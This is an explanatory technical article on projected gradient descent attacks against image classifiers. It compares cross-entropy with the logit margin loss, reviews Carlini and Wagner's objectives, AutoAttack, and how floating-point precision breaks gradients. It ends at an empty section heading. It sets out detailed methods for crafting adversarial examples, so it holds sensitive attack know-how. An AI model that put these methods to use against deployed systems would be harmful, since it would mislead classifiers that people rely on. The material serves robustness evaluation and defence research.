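# Logit margin losses in projected gradient descent attacks

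## Background: attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack finds adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from inputs it labels correctly. Researchers run it mostly on image classifiers, to measure how easily small changes to an image mislead a model and to generate training data that makes the model harder to mislead. The attack repeatedly changes the input in a direction that increases some loss function, so its results depend on which loss the researcher picks. Researchers usually pick cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise when they train most classifiers. The main alternative is a logit margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used it in a 2016 attack.

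### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits, written z_1 to z_K. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If y is the correct label, the cross-entropy is −log p_y, or −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) in terms of the logits, where log is the natural logarithm. It is near zero when the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the correct class, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

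Take a picture of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (correct) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.705 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.260 |
| truck | −1 | 0.37 | 0.035 |

The prediction is "cat", and the cross-entropy is −log 0.705, or 0.349. Adding the same constant to all three logits would change neither the prediction nor the cross-entropy, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

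### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts from an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y, and looks for a point x′ within a distance ε of x at which some other class has the largest logit. The maximum distance ε is the perturbation budget. For images, every pixel value of x′ must also be between 0 and 1.

Most papers measure perturbations with one of two distances. Under the maximum norm, ℓ∞, a budget of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial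 Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend their use because they are well-defined test conditions. They also think it almost certain that a model which fails within a small budget will fail under more realistic threats.

Random sampling is a poor way to search this region. If a classifier fails on one perturbation in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Exhaustive search is also impractical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the ℓ∞ ball around it therefore has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners. In the white-box setting, an attacker can read the model's weights and use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, to calculate the derivative of any smooth function of the logits with respect to every pixel.

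Misclassification equals 0 where the classifier is right and 1 where it is wrong, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. Suppose a small change to the cat picture moves the cat logit from 2 to 1.99 and the dog logit from 1 to 1.01. The classifier still answers "cat", so the error is still 0. But the cross-entropy rises from 0.349 to 0.355, so the attacker can see that the change went in a useful direction. A function used in place of misclassification in this way is called a surrogate loss.

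The substitution can make an attack miss an adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three classes, the first of which is correct. A point with probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has a cross-entropy of 1.08 and is classified correctly, while a point with probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0) has a cross-entropy of only 0.71 and is an adversarial example. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point and report failure. In general, a cross-entropy below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, since the true class then holds more than half the probability, and a cross-entropy above log K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the answer is correct. This range widens with the number of classes, from 0.69–1.10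 for three classes to 0.69–6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack within a fixed perturbation budget. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the surrogate loss.

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker adds a separate random number, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each pixel. A forward pass then gives the logits and the loss at this point, and a backward pass gives the gradient g of the loss, with one number per pixel.

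Next comes the step. For an ℓ∞ budget the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry of g and moves every pixel by the same amount α, the step size:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(g) )

For an ℓ2 budget the attacker divides g by its own length and moves a distance α along it:

x ← Π( x + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Both use the direction in which the loss rises fastest, among directions of unit length in the chosen norm, a rule that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states for any norm. Mądry and colleagues give a practical reason for the sign step: it makes the step size easier to choose.

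Both steps discard the size of the gradient. If the gradient over three pixels is (0.002, −0.0005, 0.0001), the sign step moves them by +α, −α and +α. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant scales every gradient entry but keeps its sign, so the attack follows the same path. The exception is a gradient entry that the computer has rounded to exactly zero, because its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move.

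The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves the point back into the allowed region if the step has taken it outside. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. For the ℓ2 ball, it means scaling the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer. The attacker also clips pixel values to the valid range, then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

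On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained against 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of the loop that checks each intermediate point for misclassification and can stop at the first success. This loop uses the surrogate loss to guide the search and the model's prediction to determine whether the attack has worked.

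The loss surface has many local maxima, so one run may end at a point that the classifier still labels correctly even though a misclassified point exists elsewhere in the ball. Attackers can therefore restart from new random points and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts help most attacks, especially on models trained for robustness, because they let the search explore more of the input space. For instance, Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tests small networks on pictures of clothing with 20 steps of 0.25ε and three random restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

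The effect of extra computation varies between models. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 93.2% with 40 steps and one start. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images, so part of the drop may be due to the sample.

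Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would reach much higher values. The conjecture does not settle whether a different surrogate loss would cause more images to be misclassified. As the example from Robey and colleagues shows, a classifier can be right at one point and wrong at another where the cross-entropy is lower.

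### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training uses the attack to build a defence. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current model, replaces the images with the perturbed versions and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the inner part maximises the loss over perturbations within the budget and the outer part minimises that worst-case loss over the weights. They do not restart PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

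The usual score for the finished model is robust accuracy, which *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, defines as the share of test inputs whose perturbed versions the classifier labels correctly. This score depends on the attack that produces the perturbed versions. True robust accuracy would count an input as correct only if no point within the budget fools the classifier. If an attack misses a point that does, the input is wrongly counted as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Gowal and colleagues note, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The stronger of two attacks on the same fixed model is the one that yields the lower robust accuracy.

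Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and for a few models a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one MNIST model whose developers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy. A stronger set of attacks lowered the figure to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true value is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, more than two points below the reported figure. Most models have no such proof, so only a better attack can show that their scores are inflated.

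Gradient masking is an extreme form of the problem, in which a model's gradients do not point towards adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail even though the examples still exist. A saturated softmax can cause this, because numerical instability can then make both the loss and its gradient zero (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024). Operations with no derivative and randomness inside the model can also cause it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on masked gradients. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

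Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, and a larger budget doesn't increase the number of successes. An unlimited budget should always bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker can replace the image altogether, so an attack that leaves accuracy above zero under those conditions is flawed.

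### APGD and AutoAttack

Plain PGD leaves the step size to the user, and the usual choices are often poor. Gowal and colleagues report that the common recipe of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about ε/10 was sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size automatically. It starts with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at checkpoints that get closer together; in a run of 100 iterations, the first three are at iterations 22, 41 and 57. At a checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. A momentum term carries part of each move into the next. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD outperformed the best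 of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one start (APGD-CE).
- APGD on a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, a rescaled logit margin. It makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It too aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
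- Square Attack, a random search that reads the model's scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

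AutoAttack has since become a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), though some researchers trim it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses the full version.

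The gap between AutoAttack and plain PGD is wider. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy under both attacks for four adversarially trained ImageNet models, using the same 1,000 images. A ResNet-101 keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, the strongest of the four, keeps 63.9% and 62.3%. AutoAttack differs from plain PGD in its losses, its step sizes and the number of attacks it combines, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the loss.

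## The logit margin as an attack objective

The margin loss compares the correct class y with its strongest competitor. At a perturbed input x′ it is

M(x′) = max_{i≠y} z_i(x′) − z_y(x′)

The runner-up is the wrong class with the largest logit, so M is the runner-up's logit minus the true class's logit. In the cat example, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, so the runner-up is dog and M is 1 − 2 = −1. The attacker tries to make M as large as possible.

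The sign of M shows whether the classifier is correct. M is positive exactly when some wrong class has a larger logit than the correct class, and negative exactly when the correct class has the largest logit. Papers differ on how to count ties, where M = 0. Robey and colleagues count only M > 0 as an error, whereas *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which studies how likely a random perturbation is to fool a classifier, also counts M = 0.

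M also equals log(p_r / p_y), where r is the runner-up, because the softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. At M = −1, the classifier gives "cat" about 2.7 times the probability of "dog". *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the margin as the sum of two cross-entropy objectives: the usual −log p_y, which pushes the input away from the correct class, and log p_r, which pulls it towards the runner-up. For the cat picture, the sum is 0.349 − 1.349 = −1.

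An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer t. The strict targeted margin is z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, which is positive exactly when the classifier predicts t. A looser version, z_t − z_y, compares t only with the correct class y. Suppose an attack tries to make a classifier label a cat image "dog", and reaches logits of 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 3 for truck. The looser margin is 1, so the classifier is wrong, but the strict margin is −2 because the prediction is "truck". M is the largest of the K − 1 looser margins, so an attacker who needs only an error can also maximise each looser margin separately and keep the best result.

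### What the maximum guarantees

Robey and colleagues prove that the largest value of M within the allowed region is positive exactly when the region contains an adversarial example. The classifier misclassifies any point where M is positive, and if the largest value is zero or negative, no wrong class beats the correct one anywhere in the region. Gowal and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for linear functions, but the proof by Robey and colleagues makes no assumption about the classifier.

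So an attacker who could maximise M perfectly would always find an adversarial example if one exists. PGD can miss one because it may stop at a local maximum.

Any function with the same sign as M also has this guarantee, including the probability margin p_r − p_y, which Xie and colleagues use as an attack loss. In the cat example, the probability margin is −0.446 and the logit margin is −1, and both become positive at the same point. The choice between them must therefore depend on how well a gradient search can increase each one.

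### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The logit margin came out of a test of that kind. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes a classifier answer a chosen class t. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition "the answer is t" directly, so they replaced it with a function f that should be zero or negative exactly when the condition holds, and then solved

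minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c weights the error against the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a weighted sum of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, all targeted, since the paper does not cover untargeted attacks. One is the logit margin max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, with negative values set to zero. Replacing t with y in this margin gives M, which PGD users maximise rather than minimise.

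In the table, "rival" means the strongest class other than t, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(u, 0). The results are for 1,000 random MNIST instances, with a target drawn at random from the wrong classes. The distortion is the mean Euclidean length of the perturbation over successful attacks.

| Objective | What the attacker minimises | Mean distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
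| f1 | a cross-entropy term | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2 | max(p_rival − p_t, 0) | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3 | softplus(p_rival − p_t) − log 2 | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5 | a logarithm of p_t | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6 | max(z_rival − z_t, 0) | 3.41 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(z_rival − z_t) − log 2 | 3.43 | 100% |

The table describes f1 and f5 in words because their printed formulas appear to contain errors. The one for f5, for instance, takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

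For each instance, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round. The figures above come from the variant they call projected gradient descent. After each step, this variant clips the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1 but, unlike the PGD of Mądry and colleagues, does not confine them to a ball of radius ε.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but their own results do not match this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with about 20% more distortion than f6, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on more than a quarter of the instances. Failures also lower the mean distortion, because the hardest images are left out of it. When the attacker had to reach the most difficult target for each image, f4 had a lower mean distortion than f6 (4.10 versus 5.89), but f4 succeeded on 35% of instances and f6 on all of them.

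The comparison between f2 and f6 is the most informative because they differ only in that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits. Both are hinges on a margin, and both reach zero exactly when t scores at least as high as every other class. Yet f2 failed on 26% of instances and needed more than four times the distortion on the rest, so a margin with the right sign can evidently still be hard to optimise.

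The probability margin can be a stronger attack objective than the logit margin. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with a fixed budget on 29 adversarially trained models, and the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy on every one, by between 0.03 and 1.56 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner's networks, by contrast, had no adversarial training. A plausible explanation for the different results is that ordinary networks are often so confident that small input changes barely affect the probabilities, while adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident.

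### The trade-off constant

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences between their objectives by the effect of c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the search never leaves the original image. If c is too large, the first steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, with little regard to distance, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. With f6, the attack rarely succeeded for c below 0.1. For c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works. This choice came within 5% of the best distortion 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

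A fixed c works well only if the two terms keep roughly the same relative weight throughout the search. To see when they do, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original image to an adversarial example. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary. An objective built directly on that probability, such as f4, needs a very large c to make any initial progress, but the same c is soon far too large. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶.

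They make the same argument about cross-entropy, reporting that its average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, an increase by a factor of about half a million. The argument depends on which label the cross-entropy uses. For the correct class, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is p_t, which is tiny at the start, as they say. For the target class, which is the label in their printed formula, the derivative is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 at the start, so the gradient would not be small. Their explanation therefore fits the cross-entropy that PGD maximises, which uses the correct class, better than the formula in the paper.

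But PGD has no constant c, because its objective contains no distance term. The projection keeps the perturbation within the budget instead. The sign step also ignores the gradient's length, so each pixel moves just as far when the gradient grows by a factor of half a million. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes vanishing gradients as Carlini and Wagner's reason for replacing cross-entropy. Vanishing gradients can affect PGD too, when gradient entries round to zero, but the argument about c cannot apply to it.

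In their experiment, f6 found closer adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network, with a mean distortion of 3.41 instead of 4.11. This does not show how many more images PGD would successfully attack at a fixed ε on a model trained to resist attack, so the case for using the margin in PGD needs other support. One possible reason to use it is that cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at an adversarial example.

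### Why cross-entropy lacks the sign property

Dividing every exponential in the softmax by exp(z_y) turns the cross-entropy into

CE = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i − z_y))

The largest term in the sum is exp(M), and each of the other K − 2 terms lies between 0 and exp(M). The cross-entropy must therefore satisfy

log(1 + exp(M)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(M))

With two classes, the two bounds are equal and the cross-entropy is an increasing function of M. Both losses then have the same maximisers, so maximising one finds an adversarial example whenever maximising the other does. With three or more classes, the bounds differ, and setting M = 0 in them gives the ambiguous range from log 2 to log K described earlier.

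Robey and colleagues' pair of points, one correct and one misclassified, can come arbitrarily close to the two ends of this range, so the range cannot be narrowed. Both points are near-ties, but the problem also occurs at larger margins. With 1,000 classes, a correctly classified point at M = −3 can have a cross-entropy as high as 3.93, if all 999 wrong classes have the same logit, while a misclassified point at M = 3 can have one as low as 3.05, if one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other wrong classes. An attacker who ranks these points by cross-entropy would choose the correctly classified one, even though its true-class logit is 3 higher than every other logit.

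The cat picture shows the cause on a smaller scale. If the truck logit rose from −1 to 0.9 and the others stayed the same, the cross-entropy would rise from 0.349 to 0.531. Dog would still be the runner-up, so M would stay at −1 and the picture would be no closer to an error. Cross-entropy rises with the logit of every wrong class, but an error occurs as soon as any one of those logits exceeds the correct class's logit.

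### A linear example with three classes

These comparisons involve probabilities chosen by hand, and a real classifier might never produce them within one small region. Robey and colleagues also construct a complete classifier for which the cross-entropy maximiser fails, an example that Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, reprints. The input has two coordinates and the three logits are linear:

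z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

The original input is (0, −1), which gives logits (1, 0, 0). Class 1 is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. After a perturbation (a, b), the logits are (1 − b, −a, a), and the cross-entropy is

log(1 + (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) · eᵇ⁻¹)

For any given a, the attacker should make b as large as the budget allows, which is √(0.64 − a²). Moving sideways raises the sum eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ, but very slowly at first, because one rival's logit falls by as much as the other's rises. It also uses up budget that would otherwise lower the logit of class 1. Here this drawback always outweighs the increase in the sum, so the best choice is a = 0 and b = 0.8.

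The margin attacker chooses differently because it maximizes the margin, which against class 3 is a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1. Within the budget, this is largest when a and b both equal 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566. Class 2 gives the mirror-image solution, with the same margin.

| Point | Perturbation | Logits | M | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original input | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0.551 | class 1 (correct) |
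| highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0.970 | class 1 (correct) |
| highest margin | (0.566, 0.566) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.131 | 0.920 | class 3 (wrong) |

The cross-entropy attack fails even though it reaches the global maximum of its loss, because the classifier labels that point, (0, 0.8), correctly. More steps or restarts would not raise the loss. An attack that checks every point it visits could still succeed by luck, since the classifier errs on about 5% of the allowed disc and a random start might land there. From such a start, continuing to increase the cross-entropy would lead back towards a correctly classified point.

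The example depends on two rival classes for which raising one's logit lowers the other's. It proves that maximising cross-entropy can fail even on a linear classifier, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens on trained networks.

### Two attacks called "CW"

Papers use the label "CW" for two different attacks. The original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for as small a perturbation as it can find. PGD-CW fixes the perturbation budget and runs PGD with M in place of cross-entropy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) defines the two goals separately, as finding the minimal perturbation and finding the "most-adversarial example", the point with the highest loss within distance ε.

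| | Original Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD-CW |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the smallest perturbation that causes the error | the largest M within a fixed budget |
| Control of distance | a penalty in the objective, balanced by c | projection after every step |
| Usual optimiser | Adam, repeated for several values of c | sign steps or normalised gradient steps |
| Result for one image | a distance | success or failure at the chosen ε |

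The original attack has versions for three measures of distance: ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of changed pixels. The ℓ2 version is the best known. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes it as the usual state of the art for ℓ2, and PGD as the equivalent for ℓ∞. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also uses "CW" for the original family and notes that it needs more computation than simpler attacks. With the settings used in the seven-objective test, the original attack takes 200,000 optimiser steps per instance, whereas many PGD evaluations use 100 or fewer.

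Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and "CW+" for the same attack with the confidence parameter κ set to 50. Croce and Hein call the loss the "CW loss" when they run PGD and APGD on it. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses the clearer name PGDCW for the attack.

A minimum-distance attack, such as the original CW attack, gives a distance for each image. Researchers can then calculate robust accuracy at any budget in the same norm by counting the images whose distance exceeds that budget, whereas one PGD-CW run gives robust accuracy at a single budget. Comparing an original ℓ2 result with an ℓ∞ PGD result changes the norm, the optimiser and the loss together, so the difference cannot be attributed to the margin. Where a paper gives only the label "CW", readers can usually identify the attack from its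 settings. A fixed ε and a step size α indicate PGD-CW, while a search over c or a table of mean distortions indicates the original attack.

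## How the gradients of the two losses differ

PGD uses only the gradient at the current point, so two losses produce different attacks only where their gradients point in different directions or where numerical error makes one of the gradients wrong. Cross-entropy and the margin loss differ in both ways.

### Two gradients from the same parts

Write ∇z_i for the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives the form that Croce and Hein use:

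∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the p_i over the wrong classes. The first term therefore splits into one share of −p_i ∇z_y for each wrong class:

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Taking out the common factor 1 − p_y leaves

∇CE = (1 − p_y) · Σ_{i≠y} w_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), with w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

The weights w_i are a softmax over the wrong classes alone, and they sum to 1. The margin loss keeps one term of this average, the one for the runner-up r, and gives it a weight of 1:

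∇M = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

This holds wherever one wrong class has a higher logit than every other wrong class. If two or more wrong classes tie for the highest logit, the gradient of M is undefined, and software typically uses the gradient for one of the tied classes.

For the cat picture, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck, the factor 1 − p_y is 0.295. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.295 times a weighted average of two terms. The first raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit and has a weight of 0.881, and the second raises the truck logit relative to the cat logit and has a weight of 0.119. The margin gradient contains only the dog term.

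### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

The same grouping works for the loss itself. Define

S = log( Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) ) − z_y

Then CE = log(1 + exp(S)), which is the softplus of S, and the earlier bounds on the cross-entropy become

M ≤ S ≤ M + log(K − 1)

S is therefore a smoothed margin to which every wrong class contributes a little. For the cat picture, S is −0.873, which lies between M = −1 and the upper limit of −0.307. The upper limit exceeds M by 2.20 with ten classes and by 6.91 with a thousand.

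Softplus is increasing, with slope 1 − p_y at S, so the gradients of CE and S point in the same direction and differ only in length. Sign steps and normalised steps both discard the length, so in exact arithmetic PGD takes the same steps on CE as on S. The same is true of APGD, which uses loss values only to check whether they have risen.

With two classes there is only one competitor, so S equals M, and both losses produce the same sequence of images from the same starting point. With three or more classes, the gradient directions can differ, but only because of the weights. In Robey and colleagues' linear example, the two wrong classes tie at the original input, so each has a weight of one half. One pulls the input to the left and the other to the right. These pulls cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, which therefore points straight at the spot where the attack fails. The margin gradient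 includes only one of the two pulls.

On real images, the two gradients can disagree at individual pixels. Suppose that brightening one pixel of the cat picture raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the truck logit relative to the cat logit at a rate of 1. The margin gradient for this pixel is +0.1, so a sign step brightens it. The weighted average in the cross-entropy gradient is 0.881 × 0.1 − 0.119 × 1, or −0.031, so a sign step darkens it. The truck term reverses the step even though truck is far from being the top class.

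The weights depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c doesn't change the prediction, but it makes the softmax over the wrong classes sharper if c > 1 and flatter if c < 1. The table shows the same pixel at different values of c. The last column gives c · (1 − p_y), the factor in front of the weighted average, which includes c because scaling the logits scales their gradients by the same amount.

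| c | Weight of truck | Weighted average for the pixel | Factor in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | −0.395 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.031 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.002 | +0.097 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | +0.100 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | +0.100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |

As c grows, the cross-entropy direction approaches the margin direction, provided that the runner-up is strictly ahead of the other wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks towards zero. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, cross-entropy fails worst on very confident classifiers, although with exact arithmetic the two losses should give almost the same attack on them.

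### What single precision does to the gradient

Most deep-learning software uses single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next number above 1 that it can represent is 1 + 2⁻²³, about 1.00000012, so adding 2⁻²⁴ or less to 1 gives exactly 1.

Suppose a correctly classified image has one serious competing class, whose logit is Δ below that of the true class. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, so the true class contributes exp(0) = 1 and the competing class contributes exp(−Δ). The softmax divides each by their sum, 1 + exp(−Δ). Once Δ reaches 24 · log 2, or about 16.6, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed p_y is then 1, so the true class's coefficient in the gradient, p_y − 1, is 0.

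The runner-up's coefficient stays nonzero until Δ reaches a much larger value, about 103, or about 87 on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero. This is because the coefficient is stored on its own, never combined with a 1 that would round it away, and single precision can hold positive numbers down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

| Gap Δ | Exact 1 − p_y | Computed 1 − p_y | Computed p_r |
|---|---|---|---|
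| 10 | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16.5 | 6.83 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.83 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 17 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² |
| 105 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

With one competitor, the cross-entropy gradient is p_r (∇z_r − ∇z_y), so the coefficients of ∇z_r and ∇z_y should be equal in magnitude. At a logit gap of 15, the computed coefficient of ∇z_y is already 17% too large. At gaps between about 17 and 103, it is zero, and the computed gradient is p_r ∇z_r. That vector is tiny, but a sign step still moves every pixel by the full amount, so the attack raises the runner-up's logit regardless of the effect on the true class's logit. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the logit of the runner-up, dog, by 1 and that of the true class, cat, by 2. The margin z_r − z_y falls, so the attacker should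 darken the pixel, but a step along the computed gradient brightens it.

Beyond a gap of about 103, every coefficient is zero and the image stops changing. Individual pixels can stop changing at smaller gaps, because backpropagation multiplies the tiny nonzero coefficients by the network's weights and some products are too small to store.

At any gap above 16.6, the computed loss, −log p_y, is also exactly 0. As long as the search stays in that region, the loss does not increase, so APGD halves its step size and returns to its starting point.

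The margin loss avoids these failures because it contains no exponentials. Its coefficients are exactly 1 for the runner-up and −1 for the true class, whatever the gap between their logits. Cross-entropy could also avoid the first failure if the software computed 1 − p_y by summing the probabilities of the wrong classes.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives cut-offs of 16.64 for half precision, 103.28 for single and 744.44 for double, and describes them as the gaps at which p_y becomes 1 and the gradient becomes 0. These figures match the second failure, where the runner-up's exponential vanishes. By the calculation above, p_y reaches 1 at much smaller gaps of about 7.6, 16.6 and 36.7. (The 16.6 appears in both lists by coincidence, as the smallest positive half-precision number happens to be 2⁻²⁴.) An attacker using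 single precision who checked only for gaps above 103 would therefore miss those between about 16.6 and 103, where the gradient is nonzero but wrong.

### Saturation in ordinary and distilled networks

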